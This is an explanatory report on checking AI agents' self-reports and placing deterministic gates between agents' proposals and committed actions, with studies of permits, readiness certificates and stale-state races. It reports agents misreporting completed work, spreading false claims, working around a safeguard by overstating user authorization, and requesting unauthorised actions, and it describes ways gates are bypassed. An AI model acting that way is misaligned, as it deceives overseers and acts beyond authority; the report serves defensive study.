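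Ash's false report spread even further. The day after the reset, Ash posted on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that nuclear options work. A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on its list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". The deletion never took place, and the other agent may have relied on Ash's post when it made the accusation.

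A short calculation shows how quickly small error rates add up. Suppose that a task passes through n handoffs, that nobody checks any of them, and that each introduces an error with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the chain contains at least one error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each handoff independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 23% of chains with five handoffs contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226). With ten handoffs, about 40% do. To keep the share below 5% for five handoffs, each handoff could be wrong only about 1% of the time.

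Independence is a strong assumption when every agent runs on the same model. If the agents tend to misread the same things, errors cluster in fewer chains. The share of affected chains is lowest, at 5%, if all five handoffs fail together or not at all, but then every handoff in an affected chain is wrong and no agent in it can catch the error. The share is highest, at 25%, if the errors never coincide.

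The 5% figure is illustrative. The formula counts every chain that contains an error, but some of these may not end in a wrong action, because a later agent may notice the error or the error may not matter. There is little direct evidence on this, and Yang and colleagues list whether unfaithful claims spread into later work as a question for future study.

### The case for relying on reports anyway

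Most of what agents report is true. Yang and colleagues found no unfaithful claim in 62.76% of the reports they sampled. Roughly four in five of the 2,356 individual claims they could settle were accurate, as calculated from the precision and recall they give for their detection software. Reports also take almost no effort to obtain, and a company that checked every sentence would lose much of the benefit of delegating the work.

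Whether a check pays for itself depends on three quantities. If a report is false with probability p, acting on a false report costs L, and a check that would catch the error costs c, then the check is worthwhile when

p × L > c

If 2% of reports are false and $100 is at stake in each, the expected loss is $2 per report. A database query costs a tiny fraction of that, while ten minutes of an accountant's time costs more. So it makes sense to check every payment against the ledger automatically, and to accept an agent's word that it has tidied the formatting of a draft. But the rate of false reports varies so much between models and tasks that a company may not know the rate for its own system until it has compared many reports with the record.

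Better training may also make reports more accurate. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's summary of Anthropic's figures, Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 misled readers in 40 of 53 incomplete reviews. This suggests that improvement on one kind of report does not guarantee improvement on another.

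According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues suspect that much of the training process still rewards the appearance of completion, since claiming to have finished a tedious job takes far less effort than finishing it. They did not test this explanation.

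Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. In rare cases during internal use, the model worked around a safeguard, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In a chain of agents, how readily an agent accepts claims of authorization matters as much as whether it reports its own work accurately, because an accurate reporter can still act on someone else's false approval.

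Even a perfectly honest agent can make a false report, because it reports what it has reason to believe, and a tool may have given it a wrong reply or the record may have changed since the agent read it. Training can reduce errors that originate with the agent, but correcting errors caused by wrong or outdated information requires checking the system's current state.

### What a self-report is good for

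An agent's report of success can trigger a check, as in StateAct, where a separate checker starts when the agent declares that it has finished. The report can also help the checker find the right record. For example, "Paid, reference 4471" is more useful than "paid" because it identifies the ledger entry to read. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of completion should identify the version or file it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and anything still unverified. Nobody has yet tested whether reports in this form lead to better decisions, but they should at least make false claims easier to expose.

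An admission of failure or doubt should be handled differently from a claim of success. If an agent writes that it could not read 15 of the receipts, the orchestrator can reassign them without first checking whether the agent is right. If the agent is wrong, the result is some duplicated reading.

Retrying whenever an agent doesn't report success is safe only if repeating the work does no harm. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as agents in simulated houses and scored the state of the house separately from the agent's final report. Two of the models achieved the required state in about 40% of episodes. When success also required a correct report, one scored 37.1% and the other 17.4%, largely because the lower-scoring model often reached the goal and then carried on without reporting it. A missing report of success is therefore weak evidence that nothing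 happened. Even when an agent reports "payment failed", the ledger needs checking before another attempt.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, 93.6% of answers to direct questions were correct, which suggests that such questions can recover much of what a routine report leaves out. An orchestrator could ask each subagent which files it did not open and which tests it did not run. The answers are still claims, but they are specific enough to check against the tool log.

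For some questions, the agent's account is the only source. No database shows why an agent chose one supplier over another or which alternatives it considered. A supervisor can use the agent's explanation to understand the decision or spot a misunderstanding, as long as no irreversible action depends on the explanation being true.

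## Separating what an agent proposes from what the system carries out

An agent can make wrong requests as well as wrong reports. An honest payment agent that has read "the expense is approved" will ask the system to pay the $100 even if the expense was never approved, so the gate has to decide whether to make the payment.

### How a gate decides

A gate cannot look up "please settle the train ticket" in a database. Designers therefore require a typed proposal, a structured request whose named fields each take a known kind of value. For the reimbursement, the fields might be the operation (pay an expense), the expense number, the payee and the amount. Salas also requires the proposal to list the records the action depends on, the supporting evidence, and the versions of the model and tools that produced the proposal.

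*Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for long-lived agents, adds the rule that a proposal cannot authorise itself. The system checks each proposal against the permissions already in force, so an agent cannot raise its own spending limit and use the new limit in the same request.

The same request can be written in different ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that first rewrites every request in one standard form. In one example, two requests to send an email list the same fields in a different order, and a third adds an empty field. All three become the same text and so have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The standard form has to keep every detail that matters. Faramesh also uses the hash to stop an action from running twice, so if the form left out the expense number, two legitimate $100 payments to one employee would look like the same payment.

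The decision d then depends only on the action A in its standard form, the policy P and the state S:

d = f(A, P, S), where d is permit, defer or deny

The function is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same decision, so an auditor can replay a decision later. For the reimbursement, it might work like this:

| What the gate finds in the finance database | Decision | Reason the agent receives |
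|---|---|---|
| An approval for this expense, payee and amount, and no earlier payment | Permit | None needed |
| No approval | Deny | No approval on record |
| An approval for $80 | Deny | Amount differs from the approval |
| A valid approval, but policy requires a person to confirm payments to new employees | Defer | Waiting for confirmation |
| No answer, because the database is down | Deny or defer | Approval could not be checked |

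The last row shows a gate that fails closed, so the system does not act if the gate cannot complete its check. Fatmi's gate denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop. The gates that Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built for a simulated airline in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open. If a gate's own code crashes, the request goes through, so a bug in the gate does not block legitimate requests. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a payment system built this way would pay unapproved expenses whenever somebody found an input that crashed the check.

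Coding agents are harder to check because they often work by running terminal commands. A short command can start a script that deletes files or sends data elsewhere, and its text may not reveal this. *Tether* (2026) runs the command in a temporary layer that holds back its file changes and network requests, and releases them only if the policy permits every action so far. *Kairos* (2026) also checks at the point of commit, and argues that this adds less overhead when violations are rare. Nobody can take back a message once it has reached an outside party, so Kairos holds such messages. If the agent needs a reply to continue, Kairos decides whether to allow the message before sending it.

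### Older roots and two recent designs

Security researchers in the early 1970s called this kind of component a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists its three classical properties: every request passes through it (complete mediation), the programs it controls cannot alter it, and people can analyse and test its behaviour.

Early work on data security mostly served military users, who wanted to keep information secret. Clark and Wilson shifted attention to businesses, which mainly need to keep their data correct. According to NIST's summary, their 1987 policy rests on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that can change the data only in ways that keep it valid. For example, it never records a payment without also reducing the bank balance to match. Purdue University's lecture slides on the model, *Integrity*,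 stress that this restriction applies to authorised users too. A gate similarly restricts an agent that is allowed to request payments.

*ConfGuard* (2026) reports that a fixed policy outside the model is now the dominant defence for agents, but developers do not get one automatically. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. By default, they control which tools a model can call but leave developers to check whether a particular payment is allowed. In a demonstration with a mock payment service, the unguarded software carried out an unauthorised payout, and the same call failed once a gate was added.

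Faramesh adds a second safeguard at the tool. When the gate approves an action, it issues a signed permit containing the policy version and fingerprints of the action and the state. The tool runs an action only if it has a matching permit, so an old permit does not work for a new action. Fatmi reports that 10,000 direct calls without a permit all failed, as did 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permit. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds.

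Fatmi works for the company that develops Faramesh and ran these tests on a single workstation, against a tool built to demand permits. The reported "coverage" of 0.9993 in normal operation is hard to reconcile with the zeros. Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not execute without a valid permit, so taken literally, about 7 in 10,000 attempts did execute without one. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately injected during the test.

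*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) presents a design for companies that run agents on many different platforms. Publishing a file may be a terminal command on one platform, a tool call on another and a step in a hosted session on a third. The design gives each action a certificate that has the same form on every platform and passes through five checkpoints. At these checkpoints, the system checks whether the action is admissible, opens a record for it, writes down the assumptions behind it, obtains any approval it needs, and records the outcome.

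The design also grades each platform by how much the system can intervene there. Code built into the platform can stop an action before it happens, whereas an "observer" connection only reports the action afterwards. An approval recorded through an observer connection therefore did not control whether the action happened, even if it looks the same in the log. In a test of 96 recorded actions on four kinds of platform, the certificates contained only 51.6% of the expected receipts from the platforms, because Wang deliberately included some platforms with weak connections. The system chose the correct route for all 96 actions, but this is little evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Wang's company sells the system, and the scenarios and thresholds are not public.

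### The argument for safety, premise by premise

The case for a gate is a short deductive argument with four premises:

1. Complete mediation: the system commits an action only if the gate has permitted it.
2. A correct check: the gate permits an action only if the policy allows it in the state that the gate read.
3. Trustworthy state: what the gate read matches the actual state in every respect that the policy uses.
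4. A policy that covers the harm: the policy allows no harmful action in the actual state.

If the system has committed an action, the gate permitted it (premise 1), so the policy allows it in the state that the gate read (2) and in the actual state (3), and it is therefore not harmful (4). None of the premises is about the agent's honesty or skill, so the conclusion holds even for an agent that is mistaken, careless or under an attacker's influence, as long as the agent cannot break a premise. The conclusion covers only harm from committed actions, not whether the work gets done.

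Premise 1 fails if an agent can produce the same effect by any other route, such as its own login to the payment service. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists routes that a deployment has to close, including files, terminal commands, network connections, code repositories, stored memory and messages to other agents. The paper's guarantee does not cover any route that stays open.

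Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, write the condition for an action a as follows:

for every available path π: if π has the same effect as a, then π passes through the check for a, or the system denies π

Gating an action is difficult because an agent may be able to produce the same effect another way. A gate on the delete tool doesn't protect a file if the agent can write a script that empties it. Li and colleagues ran 1,628 stress tests on the routes they hoped to protect and found 11 violations. Four involved programs that start other programs, three involved the handling of file paths, and four involved alternative or fallback routes. That is under 1% of the tests, but one unprotected route is enough to bypass the gate. The researchers excluded the affected routes from their guarantee. In a benchmark of office and programming tasks, the gate could control the relevant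 actions in advance for 110 of the 250 mandatory requirements (44%). For the other 140, it could only check the effects afterwards, in an isolated workspace.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three remedies for tools that bypass the gate, from weakest to strongest. A company can scan its configuration for such tools. It can put the agent on a closed network whose only exit is the gate. Or it can store all passwords and keys with the gate, which adds them to a request only after authorising it, so a tool that bypasses the gate has no credentials to use.

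Premise 2 fails when the gate's code is wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the requests their airline gates refused with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 refusals under the cancellation rule were correct, but 40 of the 42 under the baggage rule blocked a change that the reference solution makes. Because the code was deterministic, it repeated the same mistake every time.

Those 40 errors blocked legitimate work, but the opposite kind of error lets harmful actions through. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* tests its gate with a payment whose amount is "NaN" ("not a number"). In most programming languages, NaN is neither above nor below any limit, so a rule that blocks amounts above $500 would let it pass. Formal proof can remove some errors of this kind. *Tether* proves that the order of its rules does not affect the result and that a denied action leaves the state unchanged.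 These proofs cover the software that applies the rules, but a person can still write a wrong rule.

If premise 3 fails, a correct check reaches the wrong decision, as when the clerk types $1,000 for a $100 expense. The premise can also fail because the state changes between the check and the commit, or because the gate relies on validly signed but false approvals. When the premise holds, the gate protects against persuasion. In one airline task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and those without did so at most once in 16, because the gate relied on the booking and not the customer's story. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, warns that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. A gate should therefore read the approval field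 in the database, not a retrieved document that mentions an approval.

Premise 4 fails when the policy leaves something out. *Agenra* notes that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that nobody put into the policy. If the reimbursement policy covers the approval, the payee's name and the amount, but not the bank account, the gate will allow a $100 payment to a stranger's account. A policy that checks each payment separately may also miss a large purchase that an employee has split into many small ones.

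Many gates for agents allow or block an action based on where its values came from. *ConfGuard*, which protects systems for maintaining machinery, checks whether a value is physically consistent with a model of the machine. The first check can miss a physically impossible reading from an approved source, and the second can miss a plausible value from an attacker, so a company might want both.

A gate cannot enforce some rules. Reddy and colleagues limit theirs to rules that code can decide from the request and the current state, such as whether the manager has approved an expense, but not whether the expense is reasonable. Li and colleagues keep ambiguous or subjective requirements as unenforced advice to the agent. Premise 4 is also the hardest to verify. Testers can search for other routes, compare refusals with correct answers and count the stock in a warehouse, but nobody can list every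 harm that a policy should have covered.

### What models request on an invalid approval

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a gate stopped every payment with an invalid proof. The results show how often different models depend on that gate. Each approval came with a proof made up of signed statements. The tool checked that the signatures belonged to the claim and action being approved, that the proof was recent enough, and that the required people had signed. The model received only a description of the proof in words. Each model was tested on 240 cases, spread over 48 tasks, in which the proof was invalid and the underlying claim was false. In each case, the model could request the protected action, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

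| Model | Requests for the protected action | Share of 240 cases | Actions committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 125 | 52.1% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 130 | 54.2% | 0 |

The request counts, calculated from the published percentages, add up to 257. Nemotron and Llama made 255 of those requests, so the finding that the models chose a safe step after all 257 refusals, once they had a fresh copy of the record, comes almost entirely from those two models.

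Zhu and colleagues also tried ten kinds of defective proof on 30 tasks. Only one kind, a reused proof that was out of date, clearly reduced requests in at least three models. Requests fell by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude and 33.3 for Nemotron, but only 3.3 for Llama. A likely reason is that a model can spot an old date in a written description but can't tell a forged signature from a real one. The experiment did not rule out other explanations.

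### A simulated settlement with a ledger

Zhu and colleagues tested different models, but each made a single decision at a time. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) instead follows agents through a simulated week in a mining settlement called Copperhollow, where they draw water and dig, haul and deposit ore. When an agent attempts an action, software that the researchers call the institution checks it against the state of the world. The institution either records the action in a ledger, where it can't be changed later, or rejects it with a machine-readable reason.

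The inhabitants' "minds" are ordinary programs without a language model. They store beliefs, which here means statements that the program uses when it chooses an action. Before the experiments, the researchers fixed five properties that the institution should preserve whatever the minds did:

- There is a single accepted history.
- Every invalid attempt receives a refusal with a reason.
- An inhabitant's duties can be recovered from the institution's records alone.
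- The institution never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then interfered with the minds in four ways and left the institution as it was.

| Intervention | Effect on the agents | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated: the filter that decides which observations become beliefs was gone | Stored beliefs rose from about 817 to 44,021, and accepted acts fell from 16.7 to 5.7 per run | Fewer entries, all valid |
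| Killed in the middle of a task and restarted | They lost the running process and started a fresh session | Duties recovered, and no work accepted twice |
| Replaced by a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 321 to 429 accepted acts in a quiet week, compared with 16 to 18 | No work accepted twice, and no false completion accepted |
| Misled by false testimony | About 900 futile attempts per run | No false entry |

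All five properties held in every run, but the restarts tested them harder than removing the filter did. The minds without the filter did much less work and never attempted anything invalid, so the institution had nothing to refuse. In the original minds' three restart runs, the first accepted act came 20 simulated minutes after the shutdown. The language model had no stored memory, so after a restart it had to get its duties from the institution. Like the original minds, it repeated no accepted work.

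The false testimony tested the institution's refusals most heavily. The researchers told all five minds about a batch of ore that had never existed. In three runs the minds were set to trust the source, in three they were set to distrust it, and in three the statement went directly into their beliefs. The distrusting minds rejected the statement and made no attempts based on it. In the other six runs, the minds kept trying to act on the ore, and the institution refused all 5,455 attempts.

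The gate kept the falsehood out of the ledger but did not correct the minds. They wasted about 900 attempts per run because no part of their program used a refusal to change a decision. The same flaw appeared without outside deception in another experiment, where the minds generated guesses while asleep and one false guess about a delivery led to an average of 828 refusals per run. When someone else had reserved a resource it needed, the language model made one to three attempts per run, compared with 39 to 42 for the original minds. Three runs are too few to show that it stopped because it had read the refusal.

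Telling an agent why its request was refused does not always help. The original minds completed 16 accepted acts per run when they received specific reasons for refusals, and 24 when they received only a general failure signal. The researchers could not explain the difference. A payment system with a gate would therefore also need to limit retries, because an agent that requests the same unapproved $100 hundreds of times moves no money but still runs up computing costs and fills the log.

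The result on false completions is the weakest of the five. The language model claimed 2,581 times that it had completed a duty, and every claim was true, so the experiment does not show whether the institution would have caught a false one. Marsden and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the property as held but not "load-tested". Agents in other benchmarks often report success falsely, so a system outside Copperhollow would often have to reject such claims.

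### When the institution's evidence is bad

Marsden and colleagues also reversed the experiment, keeping the original minds and changing how the institution handled evidence. Saboteurs cut the supports of a mine wall at night, and the wall collapses days later. A tribunal then decides whether it was sabotage, but looks closely for tool marks only if the collapse was a surprise, because a wall already known to be failing needs no special explanation.

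The tribunal originally had no record of what a warning about a wall had replaced. A wall that looked sound until last night therefore seemed no different from one that had been failing for weeks, and the tribunal often skipped the close examination and blamed an innocent person. The repair was a single rule that made each warning keep the reading it replaced. The researchers compared 107 verdicts on sabotaged walls without the rule and 107 with it:

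| | Sabotage identified | Unexplained | Innocent person blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 35 | 28 | 44 |
| With the rule | 75 | 28 | 4 |

The tribunal turned 40 wrong verdicts into right ones because it had better evidence. It did not become more accurate by deciding less often, since the number of unexplained cases did not change. Better reasoning by a language model cannot explain the improvement either, because no model took part. The result also shows how premise 3 can fail inside the institution. The ledger reliably recorded that the wall had collapsed, but the verdict about who was responsible depended on the evidence. A gate that withheld wages from everyone the tribunal blamed would have enforced 44 false verdicts without any technical error.

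As the researchers removed more of the information about earlier readings, false blame rose from 4 to 39 of 102 verdicts. This was hard to see from outside, because the tribunal issued just as many verdicts and an indicator of whether they had sufficient grounds improved in some simulations. The only visible sign was that the count of sudden warnings fell from 35 to 0. Anyone monitoring a gate should therefore watch the evidence that goes into it as well as the decisions that come out.

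Giving the tribunal more evidence did not always help. When no tool marks were legible, a tribunal that could consult the inhabitants' beliefs blamed innocent people in 60 of 102 cases, while one without those beliefs left all 102 unexplained. The beliefs became useful once the researchers added a truthful eyewitness. The tribunal then correctly named more culprits in 9 of 11 simulations, and none of the 32 verdicts that relied on a witness named the wrong person.

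### Whether the result is true by construction

The zeros in Zhu and colleagues' commit counts are not discoveries, as they say themselves, because they built the tool to reject every invalid proof. A sceptic could object to the zeros in the other studies on the same grounds.

The gap between proposals and commits measures how much depends on the gate. Its 95% confidence interval is 39.2 to 64.6 percentage points for Nemotron and 42.1 to 65.8 for Llama. If premise 1 had failed and the tool had carried out every request, about half of these two models' cases would have ended in an unauthorised action. The gate made no difference for Claude Sonnet 5 in this test, because the model made no unauthorised requests in 240 cases over 48 tasks. It could still make such requests a few times in a hundred on other tasks.

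Marsden and colleagues answer the objection by comparing their institution to a database, which is designed to keep data consistent but is still worth testing under load. The comparison is a fair defence of the refusals, since 5,455 invalid attempts did reach the institution. However, all of them stemmed from one false statement about one batch of ore. They show that the institution reliably refuses repeated attempts of this kind, but not that it would detect many different kinds of invalid act.

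The way a gate is built also does not determine whether agents complete more tasks with it. Reddy and colleagues tested gates on airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Four gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250 runs, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with 750 runs per condition. The cancellation rule accounted for nearly all of the gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

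The gates helped because they stopped errors that the agents would not have noticed. The gates did not help on shop tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. Agents succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with gates and 40 of 64 without. In one airline task, an agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The measured gains on the airline tasks may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tested the rules on the same tasks they had designed them for. Part of the improvement may come from the reasons that the gates returned, but the researchers did not test the effect of those reasons separately.

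Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Marsden and colleagues tested a capable agent looking for a way around the gate. The models in the first study had no other route to the protected action, and nothing in the second rewarded an agent for finding one. Li and colleagues found 11 violations using prepared test cases, and an agent that can write and run its own programs might find others.

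## Checking readiness, and state that changes before the action

An agent can have permission to take an action that would be a mistake at that moment. Permission covers who the agent is and what it is allowed to do, while readiness depends on the facts when the action happens. For example, a payment agent may have permission to pay any approved expense, but it should not try to pay one from an empty account.

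He and Yu illustrate the difference with a database failover. A company runs its main database, the primary, on one machine and keeps a continuously updated copy, the replica, on another. If the primary breaks down, an agent can promote the replica to take its place. The agent may have every permission it needs and still do damage. If the replica has fallen behind, promoting it loses the latest changes. If the old primary is still running, both machines may accept changes and end up with different data. Operators therefore cut off the old primary before promoting the replica, a step called fencing.

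### From obligations to a certificate

He and Yu's method, Cognitive Admission Control, first turns the proposed failover into a list of obligations. Each obligation specifies a condition that needs evidence before the action may go ahead, the kinds of evidence that count, the system the evidence must concern and how old that evidence may be. In their sample policy, one obligation requires a database reading, at most two seconds old, showing that the replica lags by zero bytes. Another requires confirmation of the fencing.

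The evidence comes as receipts. A receipt is a signed record of one observation, with its source, its time and the version of the state that it describes. A receipt from time t_obs counts at time t only if

0 ≤ t − t_obs ≤ Δ

where Δ is the maximum age. The lower limit excludes receipts dated in the future, which would otherwise never be too old.

The controller then reaches one of three verdicts on each obligation:

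| Verdict | Evidence on the replica's lag | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | A current reading shows zero lag | Goes on to the other obligations |
| Violated | A current reading shows that the replica is behind | Refuses the failover |
| Unknown | No usable reading, or two equally trusted readings that disagree | Requests the missing evidence |

The "unknown" verdict lets the controller request a reading instead of refusing a failover that may be safe. If the missing item is a person's approval, the controller refers the case to a reviewer. The reviewer's approval cannot override another obligation that the evidence shows is violated.

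Evidence for one obligation can't make up for missing evidence for another. Measuring the lag ten times, or reasoning about it at length, gives an agent no evidence of fencing. If a gate adds points for proof of fencing to points for other reassuring signs, and admits the failover when the total reaches a threshold, it can admit a failover without any proof of fencing.

Once every obligation is satisfied, the controller issues a certificate for this exact action. The certificate also lists conditions that the gateway, which forwards the action to the database, must check again. It expires no later than the first of its receipts:

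t_exp ≤ min (t_obs + Δ), taken over all the receipts

If the controller has a lag reading valid for two seconds and a fencing confirmation valid for ten, both taken at the same moment, the certificate lasts at most two seconds. The gateway marks the certificate as used before forwarding the failover, so nobody can use it twice. If the gateway crashes between those two steps, the failover may never happen, and the agent has to apply for a new certificate.

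### Why permission cannot establish readiness

He and Yu prove that a check with access only to permissions cannot establish readiness. Let α(q, s) be the part of the state s that the permission check can read for an action q, such as the agent's identity and the name of the database. Take two states that differ only in the fencing: the old primary is cut off in s₁ and still running in s₂. Then

α(q, s₁) = α(q, s₂)

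and the check must reach the same decision in both. If it allows the failover in s₁, it also allows it in s₂, where the failover is dangerous. A controller that requires sound evidence of fencing cannot admit the failover in s₂, because a "satisfied" verdict would imply that the old primary is cut off.

The proof depends on the missing information and does not show a general weakness in permission systems. Many access-control systems can take current conditions into account, and He and Yu acknowledge that a sufficiently expressive one could implement their rules. The word "sound" also matters, because a false fencing receipt would let the controller admit s₂.

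### What the trials found

He and Yu tested the method in 2,730 trials on one computer, using no language model and a simple program in place of the database. They wrote 13 failover scenarios and ran each one 30 times with each of seven controllers, or 390 trials per controller.

| Controller | Failovers attempted | Completed without harm | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check only | 390 | 180 | 180 |
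| Live check of permission and state | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| Full method | 150 | 120 | 0 |
| Full method without the gateway's second check | 180 | 120 | 30 |
| Full method without requests for missing evidence | 120 | 90 | 0 |

The 30 runs of each scenario differ mainly in details such as machine names, so it is better to count scenarios than runs. Harm occurred in six of the 13 scenarios with the permission check, in one with the live check and in none with the full method. Reading the current state was therefore enough to prevent harm in five of the six scenarios, and the live check completed as many failovers as the full method. The live check failed only where three approving sources shared a hidden fault, a case the full method's policy was written to reject.

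The permission check also completed 60 more failovers than the other two controllers. In 30 of these, the agent had already lost its authority, so the failover broke the rules even though it did no physical harm. In the other 30, the replica was healthy but the evidence was unavailable, so the other two controllers blocked a failover that would have been safe.

In one scenario, the replica goes offline after the controller has gathered its evidence. The gateway's second check caught this every time, and without that check all 30 runs ended in harm. But He and Yu always made the change before the gateway last read the state, so the trials do not cover changes after that point.

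### Two payments from one account

Suppose an account holds $100, and agents A and B each want to pay $80 from it. Both read the balance, and a gate approves both payments because $80 is less than $100. Each decision is correct given a $100 balance, but the account can't cover both payments. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

A conditional write prevents a payment from going through if the account has changed since it was checked. The ledger gives the account a version number that increases with every change, and each payment request includes the version the decision was based on. The ledger makes the payment only if that version is still current.

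| Event | Unconditional payments | Payments conditional on the version |
|---|---|---|
| A and B read the account | $100 | $100, version 7 |
| A's payment reaches the ledger | Balance falls to $20 | Version is still 7, so the ledger pays: $20, version 8 |
| B's payment reaches the ledger | Balance falls to −$60 | Version is no longer 7, so the ledger refuses: $20, version 8 |

Agent B can then read the account again and find that it holds only $20.

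Even if the gate rereads the balance just before it forwards each payment, it may read $100 both times before either payment reaches the ledger, and so forward both. Handling one payment at a time solves this only if every change to the account goes through the gate. Otherwise, a direct debit from elsewhere could still arrive between the gate's reading and the payment. The ledger itself therefore has to test the condition and change the balance in one indivisible step. The design in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that the check and the commit use the same version of the state, or that the system check again when the version changes.

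Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared rechecking state before a write with using conditional writes. They tested sixteen operations on the PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. When they forced the state to change between the recheck and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. Conditional writes produced no unsafe results in the same cases.

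They then let other programs make changes at random times while each agent paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. Under one heavy load, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. When the agent rechecked the state before writing, that rate never exceeded 0.2%. The recheck comes after the agent's pause, so the time between check and write shrinks to the time between two database commands. This prevents most accidental collisions, but an attacker who can time a change may still make one in that interval.

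### How language-model agents handle the gap

Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of language-model agents acting on state that may have changed since they read it. Of the 66 office, travel and banking tasks it examined, 56 involved reading something and later acting as if it had not changed. These were opportunities for error, not actual errors. In one test, combining two tool calls into one cut the average gap between reading and acting from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, though the timings are dated because the model was GPT-4o. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other paper devoted to this problem. That paper showed that ten open-source browser agents were exposed because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its click.

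In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what agents do when the facts change during a task. Santos-Grueiro instructed five models to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the test withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless otherwise stated. Claude Fable 5's totals are smaller because its provider declined some of the requests.

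| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, so their main problem was a lack of information. In the runs without a signal, the agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol most because Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Even an agent that always checks can miss the withdrawal of an approval a moment later, so the service that carries out the action still has to check that the approval is valid.

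Sometimes the agent has no chance to recheck the state before its action runs. The LangChain toolkit, for example, can pause an action for a person's approval and then run it without rereading anything. In one of Santos-Grueiro's cases, each of the five models grouped two changes to a support ticket, and the approver accepted both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second, as in the two-payment problem but with only one agent. LangChain always made both changes, while a ticket service that checked the approval as it wrote always refused the second.

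The problem also occurs in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the coding and personal agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained in force after the facts had changed. For example, a user of OpenClaw could approve a script, and the agent would still run it after somebody had rewritten its contents. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so they don't show how common these failures are.

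### What the condition should cover

A version number changes with every edit, including harmless ones. If A's payment had been $15 instead of $80, the account would still have held $85, enough for B's $80, but the version check would have refused B's payment. A more specific condition, "pay only if the balance is at least $80", would have allowed it. In forced tests by Zheng and colleagues, the version check blocked actions after 80% of harmless changes, while specific conditions blocked none. Under a heavy load in which 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 33.5% of attempts with the version check and 77.8% with specific conditions.

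The version check is better than specific conditions at catching hazards the policy's author forgot. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not mention, such as an expired approval. The specific conditions stopped none of them, and the version check stopped three. It missed the other two because the change was in a different table. In one of these, another program began to depend on a file just as an agent was about to delete it.

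Even with a rule against deleting files in use, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials when it overlapped with another program starting to use the file. The database had checked for other users of the file before the new one appeared. The deletion was safe only when both programs had to take turns holding a lock, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

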